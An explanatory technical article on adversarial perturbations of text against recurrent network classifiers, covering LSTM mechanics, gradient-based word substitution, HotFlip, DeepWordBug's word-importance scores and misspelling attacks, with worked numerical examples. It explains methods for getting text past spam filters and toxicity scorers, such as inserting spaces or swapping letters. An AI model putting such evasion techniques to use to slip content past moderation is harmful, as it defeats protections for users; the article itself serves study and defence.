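# Vulnerability of recurrent neural networks to adversarial text perturbations

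## How a recurrent network reads text, and what counts as an attack

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one step at a time. At each step, it computes a new hidden state from the next input and the previous hidden state, a vector of numbers that stores information about earlier inputs. Developers have used RNNs to classify film reviews, translate sentences and recognise speech. Like other neural networks, RNNs are sensitive to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make the model err while a human reader would still give the original answer. For example, someone trying to get a message past a filter might replace one word with a synonym, misspell another, or add a harmless phrase.

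These attacks alter only the text given to a trained model, not the model itself. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, call them evasion attacks and distinguish them from poisoning attacks, in which the attacker adds false examples to the training data. In a recurrent network, an altered word affects the hidden state, which the network uses to process every word that follows. The effect of a change therefore depends on its position in the text as well as on the word itself.

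### Tokens, embeddings and the unknown token

A network computes with numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. It then gives each token a vector, called its embedding. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a dictionary of 10,000 words frequent in film reviews. Their program looked up each word's number in the dictionary and replaced that number with a vector of 128 coordinates. Embeddings usually place words that occur in similar contexts near one another, so "film" and "movie" end up close together.

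The dictionary had one further entry, the unknown token, which stood for every word outside the 10,000. Many attacks depend on it. A person who sees "brillaint" in a film review reads it as "brilliant". A word-level model without that spelling in its vocabulary maps it to the unknown token, which it also uses for rare surnames and other typing errors, so whatever the word conveyed about the film is lost. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, describe a family of attacks that misspell words so that the model treats them as unknown. Character-level models avoid this problem because their vocabulary is the alphabet, but every altered letter still changes their input.

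### The recurrence and the LSTM

In its basic form the network updates its state like this:

```
h_t = tanh(W h_(t-1) + U x_t + b)
```

Here x_t is the embedding of token t, h_(t-1) is the state after the previous token, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. Training sets the matrices W and U and the vector b, which the network reuses at every step. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) cites Elman (1990) for the general design.

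As a toy example of the formula, suppose that the state and input are single numbers, with W = 0.9, U = 1 and b = 0, and that a favourable word has the value 1 and an unfavourable one −1. Starting from 0, a network that reads a favourable word and then an unfavourable one has the states 0.76 and −0.30. In the opposite order, its final state is +0.30. Adding up the word values would give 0 in both cases. If two neutral words of value 0 follow a favourable one, the states are 0.76, 0.60 and 0.49. An attacker who replaces the favourable word with an unfavourable one reverses the sign of all three. Changing a token leaves earlier states unchanged but can change every state from that token onwards, although in this example the difference shrinks as the text goes on.

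That shrinking is a nuisance in training, because the network struggles to connect an error at the end of a long text with a word near its beginning. The long short-term memory (LSTM) network is the best-known remedy. It adds a second vector, the memory cell c_t, and three gates, each of which is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, set out the standard version. Without its optional connections from the cell to the gates, which some studies omit, the equations are:

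```
i_t = σ(U_i x_t + W_i h_(t-1) + b_i)       input gate
f_t = σ(U_f x_t + W_f h_(t-1) + b_f)       forget gate
o_t = σ(U_o x_t + W_o h_(t-1) + b_o)       output gate
z_t = tanh(U_z x_t + W_z h_(t-1) + b_z)    new content
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ z_t            memory cell
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                      hidden state
```

Here σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell stays, the input gate how much new content enters, and the output gate how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. As *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015) explains, the output gate lets the cell hold information that is irrelevant to the current output but may matter later. *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) describes h as a fast state, which the network rewrites at every step, and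 c as a slow one. The first LSTMs had no forget gate, but when Greff and colleagues removed or altered one component at a time, in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music, they found it to be one of the two most important components.

Because the gates depend on the current token, an attacker who substitutes a word can change how much of the earlier text the network retains, as well as introducing the new word's content. Each entry of the cell keeps almost none of its previous value when the corresponding entry of f_t is close to 0, and almost all of it when that entry is close to 1. The equations allow this, but experiments are needed to determine how often it happens in a trained model.

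### From states to an answer

Many text classifiers use a bidirectional LSTM, which combines the states of one LSTM that reads the text forwards and another that reads it backwards. Altering a token therefore affects the combined states at every position, because it changes the forward states after the token and the backward states before it.

The model still has to turn a row of states into one answer. It usually takes the last state of each reader, but it can also average the states at all positions, (h_1 + … + h_n)/n, as Papernot and colleagues did. In *Why and when should you pool?*, Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020) compared these options on four classification tasks with texts of more than 100 words, and measured how strongly the training error depended on the hidden state at each position. Early in training, after 500 film reviews, this dependence fell to the order of one in a million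 towards the middle of the text in the model that used only last states, but was nearly the same at every position in the models that pooled all positions. Further training reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it.

They then padded reviews with random sentences from Wikipedia at test time. The last-state model lost more accuracy with padding on both sides of the review than on one, which is consistent with the model relying on the two ends of the text. Averaging also did badly, and Maini and colleagues suspect that equal weights let the filler outweigh the review. Models that took the largest value in each coordinate, or that learned a weight for each position, did much better. Random padding is a milder test than a deliberate attack, but these results indicate that the step after the recurrence affects where a text is vulnerable.

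### Order, position and the contrast with attention

The sentence "The film was short but not dull" becomes a complaint if "not" is deleted, or if it is moved to give "The film was not short but dull." In a recurrent network, "not" changes the hidden state the network has when it reads "dull", so the same embedding of "dull" leads to a different result. This effect of earlier tokens on later computation through the hidden state is temporal dependence. Spatial dependence is the effect of a token's position and the tokens around it, in this case whether "not" is next to "short" or "dull". The two are hard to separate in a forward-reading network, because it represents position only through the order of its updates.

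Transformers handle context differently, through self-attention. For every token, a self-attention layer computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. A transformer that generates text masks later tokens, but each token can still draw directly on all the earlier ones. By contrast, *Poolformer* (2025) notes, a recurrent network has only the current token and a compressed representation of the past. Information about a "not" forty tokens back must persist through forty updates. According to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, self-attention connects all positions in a constant number of sequential operations, while a recurrent layer needs a number that grows with the length of the text. *Exploring the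 role of (self-)attention in cognitive and computer vision architecture* (2023) gives the same orders of growth for the length of the path between two tokens. However, attention compares every pair of tokens, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length.

LSTMs were among the most common models for text classification in 2016, according to *A Way out of the Odyssey*. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) called the transformer the dominant approach to language tasks. Recurrence has since returned in state space models such as Mamba, whose state update is linear. Some current language models use them.

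### What counts as an adversarial perturbation of text

For images there is a short definition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, look for the smallest vector r that, when they add it to an image x, makes the classifier f give a wrong label l of their choice:

```
minimise ||r||_2   subject to   f(x + r) = l   and   x + r in [0,1]^m
```

The m pixel values are numbers between 0 and 1, the length of r measures how far the image has moved, and a short enough r is invisible. None of this applies to text without modification. *Generating Textual Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Models* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons. First, tokens are discrete, so 0.01 cannot be added to a word. Second, readers and spelling checkers notice altered words. Third, a small edit can change the meaning of a text, as deleting a negation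 does, whereas altering a few pixels does not turn a cat into another animal.

An attacker must substitute whole words, because adding a small vector to a word's embedding almost never produces the embedding of a real word. The number of possible substitutions grows quickly with the number of words replaced. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 700,000 ways to replace one word in a 70-word text and about 240 billion ways to replace two.

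Morris and colleagues therefore define a successful attack by its constraints. It starts from a text that the model classifies correctly, achieves the attacker's goal, and satisfies whichever of four conditions the situation calls for:

- semantics: the text keeps its meaning;
- grammaticality: the change introduces no errors;
- overlap: the new text stays close to the old one, character by character;
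- non-suspicion: a reader would not guess that anyone had tampered with it.

A plagiarist who wants to get past a checker needs correct grammar, but people sharing an illegal document may not mind if it looks altered. Even a change that preserves meaning is not always a valid attack. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. If an attacker deletes "not" from the film review's "short but not dull", the meaning changes, and a model that switches from positive to negative is correct.

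### Access and measurement

The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker can observe. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute how the output responds to each input. In a black-box attack, the attacker submits texts and receives output scores, such as a probability of 0.93 that a review is positive. In a hard-label attack, the attacker receives only the final label. Scores are much more useful in practice, because an attacker who sees an edit lower the score from 0.93 to 0.88 knows to continue in that direction, but can learn almost nothing from an unchanged label. Zhang and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, call both cases "black-box", so two papers that use the word may have tested attackers of quite different strength. White-box access is rare outside the laboratory, but researchers study it because a model that withstands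 an attacker with full knowledge should withstand the others.

Attackers also differ in whether they want one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) or any wrong answer (an untargeted attack). The two are the same for a classifier with two classes, because only one wrong answer is possible.

The simplest way to measure the size of a change is to count the altered words or calculate their share of the text. Edit distance counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. It suits little besides misspellings, because it doesn't measure differences in meaning. For example, "good" and "food" are one edit apart, while "movie" and "film" are five edits apart and mean the same thing.

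Papers usually measure the damage by accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attacker has changed them. Many report the success rate instead, the share of attempts that find a working perturbation. If a model is right on 80% of texts and the attack succeeds on three quarters of those, accuracy under attack is 20%. Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the constraints on the perturbations. When Morris and colleagues tightened the requirements on meaning and grammar for one synonym attack but kept its search procedure, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

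### Attacks before 2016

People were disguising text from classifiers well before neural networks read much of it. Spammers had already begun padding messages with words typical of legitimate email when Lowd and Meek tested the tactic in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They trained two filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked far better. With the right source of word counts, adding fewer than 150 of these words got half of the blocked spam past either filter.

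When the attacker could send test queries to the filter, 30 words were enough, and the attacker needed to see only the label the filter gave each message. The attacker starts from a legitimate message, then removes its words and adds words from a spam message, one at a time, until the label changes to spam. The last two versions differ by a single word, but the filter labels one legitimate and the other spam. The attacker then adds each dictionary word in turn to the version that is barely spam, and keeps the words that make the filter accept it.

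Both filters add up one weight per word and compare the total with a threshold, so a good word helps the attacker equally wherever it appears. In a recurrent network, a word's effect can depend on its position.

Work on images began separately. Xu and colleagues report that in 2013 Biggio and others attacked support vector machines and small neural networks that recognised handwritten digits. In December of that year Szegedy and colleagues showed the same effect in deep networks and called the altered images "adversarial examples". One network misclassified every digit they had altered by a slight, calculated amount, but it still classified about half the digits correctly when random noise made them hard for people to read. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. Researchers are still working on why this happens. *Most Convolutional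 Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits the first observation to Szegedy and colleagues and lists a decade of attempted explanations.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that the cause is linearity. Take a unit that sums n inputs with weights of average size m. If every input shifts by a tiny ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by εmn, and with enough inputs this is large even when ε is too small to see. The argument led to a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

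```
η = ε sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y))
```

J is the training error of a model with parameters θ on input x with correct answer y, and the gradient ∇_x J gives the direction in which to change each component of x to raise that error. On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, the perturbation η made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the weakness to be general, and they named LSTMs among the networks deliberately designed to behave very linearly so that they would be easier to train. Their supporting experiments used image classifiers, for which any small step along the gradient gives another usable input.

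## 2016: the first attack, using gradients through time

In 2016 Papernot and colleagues found a way to attack recurrent networks. To their knowledge, all earlier attacks on neural networks had targeted classifiers, mostly image classifiers. They had to overcome two obstacles. The first was computing the derivative of the model's error with respect to its input, which the fast gradient sign method uses. In a network without loops, the chain rule gives this derivative layer by layer, but it does not apply directly to a recurrent network, whose hidden state feeds back into its own computation. The second obstacle was that a word, unlike a pixel, cannot change by a small amount.

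### Unfolding the network

Writing out a separate copy of the network for each token removes the loop. A three-word text needs three copies with the same W, U and b, and each passes its state to the next. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) describes the result as a deep network with one layer per time step. Developers already used this unfolding, which dates from the 1980s, to train recurrent networks by differentiating the error with respect to the weights and then adjusting the weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the inputs instead.

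Suppose that the model bases its answer on the last state, h_n, and the attacker wants to know how strongly h_n responds to the embedding x_k. Differentiating the update equation of a simple recurrent network gives two pieces:

```
∂h_t/∂h_(t-1) = D_t W      effect of the previous state
∂h_t/∂x_t     = D_t U      effect of the current token
```

D_t is a diagonal matrix that contains the slope of tanh for each coordinate at step t, which is 1 − h_t². A change to token k enters at step k and then passes through every later step, so the pieces multiply:

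```
∂h_n/∂x_k = (D_n W)(D_(n-1) W) … (D_(k+1) W) D_k U
```

The derivative for the last word contains no factor of W, the one for the word before it contains one, and the one for the first word contains n − 1. These derivatives make up the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes with each input. For a single output score, the attacker gets the derivatives at all positions by running the unfolded network once forwards and once backwards. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) avoids unfolding by treating the attack as a control problem and computing each perturbation as its input arrives.

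### Why influence fades or grows with distance

The product is easiest to follow when the state and the input are single numbers, with U = 1 and b = 0:

```
h_t = tanh(w h_(t-1) + x_t)
```

Take the inputs 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1, with w = 0.9 and a starting state of 0. The states are 0.197, 0.077 and 0.168, and the slopes of tanh at the three steps are 0.961, 0.994 and 0.972. The sensitivities of the last state are therefore:

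```
to the third input:   0.972                              ≈ 0.97
to the second input:  0.972 × 0.9 × 0.994                ≈ 0.87
to the first input:   0.972 × 0.9 × 0.994 × 0.9 × 0.961  ≈ 0.75
```

The same calculation with other values of w gives:

| w | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 1.5 | 1.79 | 1.24 | 0.86 |

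An attacker can use these numbers to predict the effect of an edit. With w = 0.9, changing the first input from 0.2 to −0.2 should lower the last state by 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. It actually falls by 0.31, from 0.17 to −0.14, which changes its sign. With w = 0.5, the same edit only lowers the last state from 0.10 to about 0, because most of the first input's effect has faded.

These differences grow with the length of the text. In a review of 71 words, 70 updates separate the first word from the last state. With w = 0.9, the sensitivity to the first word is at most 0.9^70, or about 0.0006. With w = 0.5, it is below 10^−21. When the state is a vector, the bound depends on how much W can stretch it. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so if W multiplies the length of every vector by at most s, and s is below 1, the product shrinks at least as fast as s^(n−k). Pascanu and colleagues derive an exponential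 bound of this kind. They also consider networks that use the logistic function, whose slope is at most 1/4, so influence fades even when W stretches vectors by a factor of three. This fading is the vanishing gradient, the training problem that the LSTM addresses.

The opposite effect, the exploding gradient, can occur only if W stretches some vectors by a factor of more than 1, and even then the slopes of tanh may cancel the growth. The scalar network shows both effects when w = 1.5. If the first input is 0.01 and all later inputs are 0, the state climbs to about 0.86 within twenty steps and stays there. If the first input is −0.01 instead, the state goes to −0.86, so an initial difference of 0.02 grows to 1.72. Once the state has settled, tanh is so flat that small changes fade. Pascanu and colleagues explain such jumps by dividing the possible starting states into regions, according to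 where the network eventually settles. A small change has a large effect only if it moves the state across a boundary between regions.

If a simple network reads out its last state and the influence of earlier inputs fades, the best place for an edit is therefore near the end of the text, other things being equal. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved that influence also fades exponentially in a family of newer recurrent models that includes Mamba. They then tested the effect of noise on small images, which the models read as sequences of 1,024 pixels. Random noise in the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67% to 13%, while noise in the first 32 cut it only to 66%. A transformer lost more accuracy from noise at the start than at the end.

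### How memory cells and averaging keep early words influential

An LSTM weakens this dependence on position. Along the direct path from one memory cell to the next, each entry is multiplied only by the forget gate, not by W. The original design had no forget gate and fixed this factor at 1, which *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes as a solution to the vanishing gradient. With a forget gate close to 1, the derivative still passes through many steps almost unchanged. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the memory of a well-trained LSTM at several hundred steps.

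A gate below 1 still causes exponential fading, though the fading can be slow. In *Slower is Better*, Chien, Turek and colleagues (2021) consider an LSTM that receives no further input and whose forget gate depends only on its bias b_f. After m steps the cell retains a fraction f^m of its content, where f = σ(b_f). If f is 0.97, 12% remains after 70 steps and 0.2% after 200. A bias of 1 gives f = 0.73, so only 0.2% remains after 20 steps. Maini and colleagues started training from a bias of 1, which helps explain why the middle of a review had so little influence early in training. With a lower starting bias, the gradient in the middle was nearly 10^−15 times its size at the ends. In a trained network the gates also respond to the text, so these figures illustrate the mechanism rather than the behavior of any particular model.

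Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018), in *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, measured how the influence of earlier words fades in an LSTM they had trained to predict the next word of newspaper text. They computed the derivative of the memory cell with respect to each earlier word's embedding and averaged it over the corpus for each distance. The influence dropped sharply over about five words, but some remained after more than 20. Among the word classes they compared, pronouns had the strongest immediate effect on the cell, followed by nouns and verbs. Effects whose direction varies between sentences partly cancel in the average, so it may understate how much an individual word matters.

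Averaging the states changes the calculation more radically. If the classifier uses the mean of all the states, the sensitivity to word k is a sum:

```
∂(mean of h)/∂x_k = (1/n)(∂h_k/∂x_k + ∂h_(k+1)/∂x_k + … + ∂h_n/∂x_k)
```

The first term involves no recurrent step, so every word can affect the answer without going through a long chain of updates. Early words also contribute to more states than late ones. In the scalar example with w = 0.5, the sensitivities of the mean to the three inputs are 0.56, 0.50 and 0.33, whereas those of the last state were 0.24, 0.50 and 0.99. Averaging therefore makes the first input the most influential instead of the least. For a 71-word text with w = 0.9 and all slopes set to 1 for simplicity, the sensitivity of the mean is 0.14 to the first word and 0.014 to the last.

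An attacker who habitually edits late words could therefore be choosing the worst place to edit when the model averages. Maini and colleagues tested the effect of position by replacing words with the unknown token and recording how much the model's confidence changed. In texts of 400 to 500 words, they replaced five consecutive words at a time. Bidirectional LSTMs that used only last states were sensitive mostly to words at the two ends, while models that pooled all positions showed no such pattern. Even in texts of 50 to 60 words, models without pooling were more sensitive to words at the ends.

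### Choosing a replacement word

Papernot and colleagues built a film-review classifier with an LSTM layer followed by an average over all positions. A final layer converted the average into probabilities for "positive" and "negative". They trained the classifier on a little over 2,000 reviews and kept 500 others for testing.

At each position, the derivative of a class score is a list of 128 numbers, one for each coordinate of the embedding. The attack differentiates the raw scores rather than the probabilities because the calculation is more stable. When the predicted class has a probability of 99.9%, changing its score barely changes that probability. With only two classes, lowering one probability raises the other, so the attacker needs only the derivatives for the currently predicted class.

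For an image, the attacker would now shift every coordinate slightly. A developer who only wants to train a model on perturbed embeddings could do the same with text, but an attacker has to submit actual words. The algorithm therefore searches for a word that lies in roughly the right direction:

1. Record the model's current answer, y, and select a word in the review.
2. Take the sign of the derivative of y's score for each coordinate of that word's embedding. A plus sign means that raising the coordinate supports the current answer, so the attacker wants to lower it.
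3. Subtract the embedding of each dictionary word from that of the selected word, and take the signs of the differences.
4. Substitute the dictionary word whose signs agree best with those from step 2.
5. Run the model on the new text. Stop if the answer has changed, and otherwise select another word.

Step 4 corresponds to this formula, where x_i is the embedding of the selected word, D the dictionary and J_i the derivative at position i:

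```
replacement = the z in D that minimises || sgn(x_i − z) − sgn(J_i) ||
```

Every mismatched sign adds the same amount, so in practice the algorithm chooses the word with the fewest mismatches out of 128. It does not have to run the network on each of the 10,000 candidates.

Because this shortcut compares only signs, it ignores the sizes of the derivatives and of the changes in each coordinate. Suppose that an embedding has two coordinates, that the selected word is (0.4, 0.1), and that the derivatives are 2.0 and −0.1. A replacement at (0.3, 0.5) has both signs right but lowers the score by only about 0.24. One at (−0.8, 0.0) has the second sign wrong but lowers the score by about 2.39, because it moves much further in the coordinate with the larger derivative. The algorithm picks the first. It also ignores how far the replacement is from the original word, so it does nothing to keep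 their meanings close.

Papernot and colleagues gave no rule for choosing the word in step 1, although they could have used the size of the derivatives. Their algorithm, as written, also keeps using derivatives computed on the original review after it has replaced words. In an LSTM, replacing a word changes the gates at later positions, so those derivatives become less accurate as the attack proceeds.

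*HotFlip* (2017), a later white-box attack that its developers aimed at a classifier reading single characters, uses the gradient to choose the position and the replacement together. *OutFlip* (2021) sets out the calculation for words. Let L be the model's error, and let x_(i,a) be 1 if word a stands at position i and 0 otherwise. The estimated effect of replacing a with b is then:

```
change in L ≈ ∂L/∂x_(i,b) − ∂L/∂x_(i,a)
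```

The attacker computes this estimate for every candidate at every position, then makes the substitution with the highest value. In the version *OutFlip* describes, the new word must also have the same part of speech as the old one and a sufficiently similar meaning.

### Results on film reviews

Papernot and colleagues got their classifier to misclassify all 2,000 training reviews. The reviews averaged 71.06 words, and the attack changed an average of 9.18 of them, or about 13%. One review originally read, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." Replacing "I" with "Excellent" was enough to change the classification. The new word comes first, nine updates before the end, but averaging lets it affect the classification even if those updates erase it from the network's state.

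Both this algorithm and *HotFlip* use a derivative to choose a replacement, but a derivative describes small changes and the replacement may be a large one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, had already found a case where the derivative misleads. They gave three sentiment classifiers the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting." In the simple recurrent network, the derivatives were large for the second clause and close to zero for the first. Yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, and it classified the second clause alone as positive, so it must have been using the first clause. The LSTM's derivatives were larger for the first clause.

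A nearly flat part of tanh can produce this effect. In the scalar network with w = 0.9 and inputs 3, 0 and 0, the sensitivity of the last state to the first input is only about 0.003, because tanh is nearly flat at 3. Yet replacing the 3 with −3 changes the last state from 0.57 to −0.57. An attacker who ranked inputs by their derivatives would rank this decisive input last. Gradient attacks can therefore miss weaknesses, so their failure on a text does not prove that the text is safe.

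### Steering one step of an output sequence

In their second experiment, Papernot and colleagues attacked a network that outputs a sequence instead of a label. The attacker chooses a desired output y* and looks for the smallest change z that brings the network within a tolerance Δ of it:

```
minimise ||z||   subject to   ||f(x + z) − y*|| < Δ
```

The researchers used a simple recurrent network and 100 pairs of artificial input and output sequences, each ten steps long, with five numbers per input step and three per output step. They generated the data so that each output step correlated strongly with the input one or two steps earlier. Because the inputs were ordinary numbers, this attack needed no dictionary.

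The Jacobian now has an entry for every combination of input step i and output step j. Entries with i greater than j are zero, since a forward-reading network cannot use an input it has not yet received. To change output step j alone, the attacker looks for an input step with a large entry for j and small entries for the other output steps. In their one example, Papernot and colleagues altered one number at output step 5 and another at step 8, mainly by changing one number at input step 4 and one at step 6. The gaps between these input and output steps match the delays in the artificial data, so the Jacobian correctly reflected the temporal dependence the network had learned. They present this only as an illustration and leave a quantitative evaluation to later work. The sequence's ten steps are also too few to test whether an attacker could exploit a connection across a long text.

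### How far the evidence goes

The 100% error rate applies to training reviews, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. Its accuracy on unseen reviews was 78.21%, and the gap suggests that it had partly memorised the training set. Editing a memorised review may affect the classifier differently from editing a new one. The label might be easier to change if the model relied on accidental combinations of words, or harder to change if the model had become very confident. Papernot and colleagues do not report an attack on the test reviews. They also do not report how many random replacements would have changed the label, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the gradient. Because their algorithm could keep replacing words until it succeeded, the average of 9.18 words replaced is more informative than the 100% error rate.

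Three Stanford students, Anderson, Bartolo and Tandon, later ran a similar attack on unseen reviews in *Crafting Adversarial Attacks on Recurrent Neural Networks*. They used their LSTM's output after the last word instead of averaging. They replaced the most recent words first, reasoning that an LSTM's memory is finite, and allowed up to 35 changes in each review, which they had cut off at 250 words. They also changed the selection rule, choosing the word whose embedding lay furthest along the desired direction. Accuracy fell from 82.24% on the clean test set to 39.86% under attack, though the second figure is based on only 291 reviews (116 classified correctly). The attack therefore works beyond the training set, but not on every review when the number of changes is limited. They did not try the same attack on other positions, so their result does not show that recent words were the best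 choice.

Neither experiment restricted replacements to words that a reader would accept. "Excellent wouldn't rent this one" is ungrammatical, although a person would still take it as a complaint. But if a 71-word review has nine such substitutions and several are strong words of praise, the review may become mixed or meaningless, and the original label is no longer clearly right. Anderson and colleagues turned "This excellent movie made me cry!" into "This excellent tsunga telsim grrr cry." Many of these texts would fail the grammar condition that Morris and colleagues set out, and some would fail the condition on meaning. Papernot and colleagues recognised the problem and named grammar as a subject for further work.

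Their attack also requires white-box access. Papernot and colleagues suggested a possible way around this, which had already worked on other neural networks. An attacker queries the target for labels, trains a substitute model on them, and computes the substitute's gradients. Altered inputs that fool the substitute often fool the target as well. Papernot and colleagues left adapting this method to recurrent networks for later research.

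## 2017 and 2018: finding the decisive words without seeing inside the model

An attacker usually cannot compute a text classifier's gradients, because the model runs on another company's server. Google's Perspective API, for example, scores how toxic a comment is but gives no access to the model. According to *HotFlip*, Hosseini and others found in 2017 that they could change this score drastically just by putting spaces or dots between letters. It is easy to guess which word to disguise in an abusive comment, but in a news report or a long review the attacker first has to find out which words the classifier relies on.

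Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, described DeepWordBug, an attack that finds the decisive words by querying the model. It submits altered copies of the text, ranks the words by how much the output score changes, and misspells the top-ranked words. The attack needs the model's output scores, not just the final label.

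### Four ways to score a word

Instead of estimating the effect of a change from a gradient, an attacker with queries can make the change and measure the response. Let F be the probability that the classifier gives to its original answer, and x_1 … x_n the words of the text. Gao and colleagues define four scores for word i:

```
Replace-1(i) = F(x_1 … x_n) − F(x_1 … x_(i-1), unknown, x_(i+1) … x_n)
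Head(i)      = F(x_1 … x_i) − F(x_1 … x_(i-1))
Tail(i)      = F(x_i … x_n) − F(x_(i+1) … x_n)
Combined(i)  = Head(i) + λ Tail(i)
```

Replace-1 replaces a word with the unknown token. The Temporal Head Score compares the model's output on the text up to and including word i with its output on the text before word i. The Temporal Tail Score compares the output on the text from word i onwards with the output on the text from the next word onwards. The Combined Score adds the Head and Tail scores, with a weight λ that the attacker chooses. A high score means the word supports the model's current answer.

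Suppose that a classifier gives "The film was not dull" a probability of 0.80 of being positive. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) The attacker submits the beginning of the sentence, one word longer each time, and then does the same from the end:

```
from the beginning             from the end
(nothing)              0.50    (nothing)              0.50
The                    0.50    dull                   0.10
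The film               0.52    not dull               0.76
The film was           0.50    was not dull           0.78
The film was not       0.35    film was not dull      0.80
The film was not dull  0.80    The film was not dull  0.80
```

For Replace-1, the attacker submits the whole sentence five more times, each time with the unknown token in place of one word. The probability is 0.79 without "The", 0.77 without "film", 0.78 without "was", 0.12 without "not" and 0.55 without "dull". With λ = 1, the four scores are:

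| Word | Replace-1 | Head | Tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| film | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| was | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| not | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| dull | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.40 | 0.05 |

Head ranks "dull" first, because the probability jumps from 0.35 to 0.80 when that word completes the phrase. It ranks "not" last, because at that point there is nothing to negate. An attacker using Head would make "dull" unknown, which gives a probability of 0.55, so the answer is still "positive". The other three scores all rank "not" first, and making it unknown lowers the probability to 0.12. This sentence favors Tail because the negation comes before the word it negates. In "Dull it was not", the negation comes after, and Head would probably do better.

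Replace-1 has an advantage against a word-level model because its trial edit and the real misspelling both turn the word into the unknown token. The score therefore gives the exact effect of the first edit. It can mislead for later edits because DeepWordBug ranks the words only once, on the original text. For example, once "not" has been misspelled, "dull" supports the answer the attacker wants, and misspelling it too would probably undo some of the damage.

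### What the scores cost

For a text of n words, Replace-1, Head and Tail each need about n queries, and Combined needs about twice as many. Gao and colleagues point out that a recurrent network can produce all the Head scores in a single forward pass. This works for an LSTM that processes text only forwards and predicts from its last state. Its state after "The film was" is the same whether or not "not dull" follows, so applying the final layer to each state gives the prediction for each shortened text.

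The shortcut fails for the bidirectional LSTM that Gao and colleagues attacked, because its backward half has to run again for every shortened text. In the full sentence, the backward half processes "dull" and "not" before it reaches "was", but in the shortened text "The film was" it starts at "was". A black-box attacker couldn't use the shortcut anyway, because they see only the final answer and have to submit each shortened text separately. OpenAttack, a toolkit that reimplements published attacks, submits them this way.

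Later software mostly leaves out the scores based on word order. OpenAttack uses Replace-1 by default. Its code for the other three scores takes the absolute value of each difference and then edits the words with the smallest values first, so a comparison of the four scores using this code would reverse those three rankings. Gao and colleagues later moved their project into a toolkit called TextAttack, whose version of DeepWordBug ranks words by importance without mentioning Head or Tail. It also skips stop words, the very common words that many language programs ignore, and lists of these often include "not", the decisive word in the example. Zhang, Ye and colleagues write in *AdaptiveWordBug* that ranking words by importance remains the typical framework for word-level attacks.

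### Misspelling the chosen words

DeepWordBug misspells words in order of their ranking until it reaches its edit limit. It can swap two adjacent letters, which counts as two edits, or substitute, delete or insert a letter, so "Artist" becomes "Artsit", "Arxist", "Artst" or "Articst". A word-level model without these spellings in its dictionary maps all four to the same unknown token, so the type of misspelling made little difference in the experiments. Varying the dictionary size between 5,000 and 20,000 words also made little difference.

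People can still read words with swapped letters. Gao and colleagues cite psychologists who found that swapped letters slowed reading by only about 11%. In one spam email offering cheap loans, the sender had already split "refinance" into "ref inance". The attack changed "news" to "nwes" and "thousands" to "thuosands", and the classifier's spam score fell from 1.00 to 0.14.

A misspelling might accidentally produce another word in the dictionary, especially if the original word is short. Of the 75 ways to substitute one letter in "not", at least 15 give another English word, such as "got", "hot" or "now", and "now" turns the example sentence into a real complaint. Gao and colleagues consider such accidents very unlikely because there are about eight billion strings of seven letters and a dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words, but a one-letter edit does not produce a random string.

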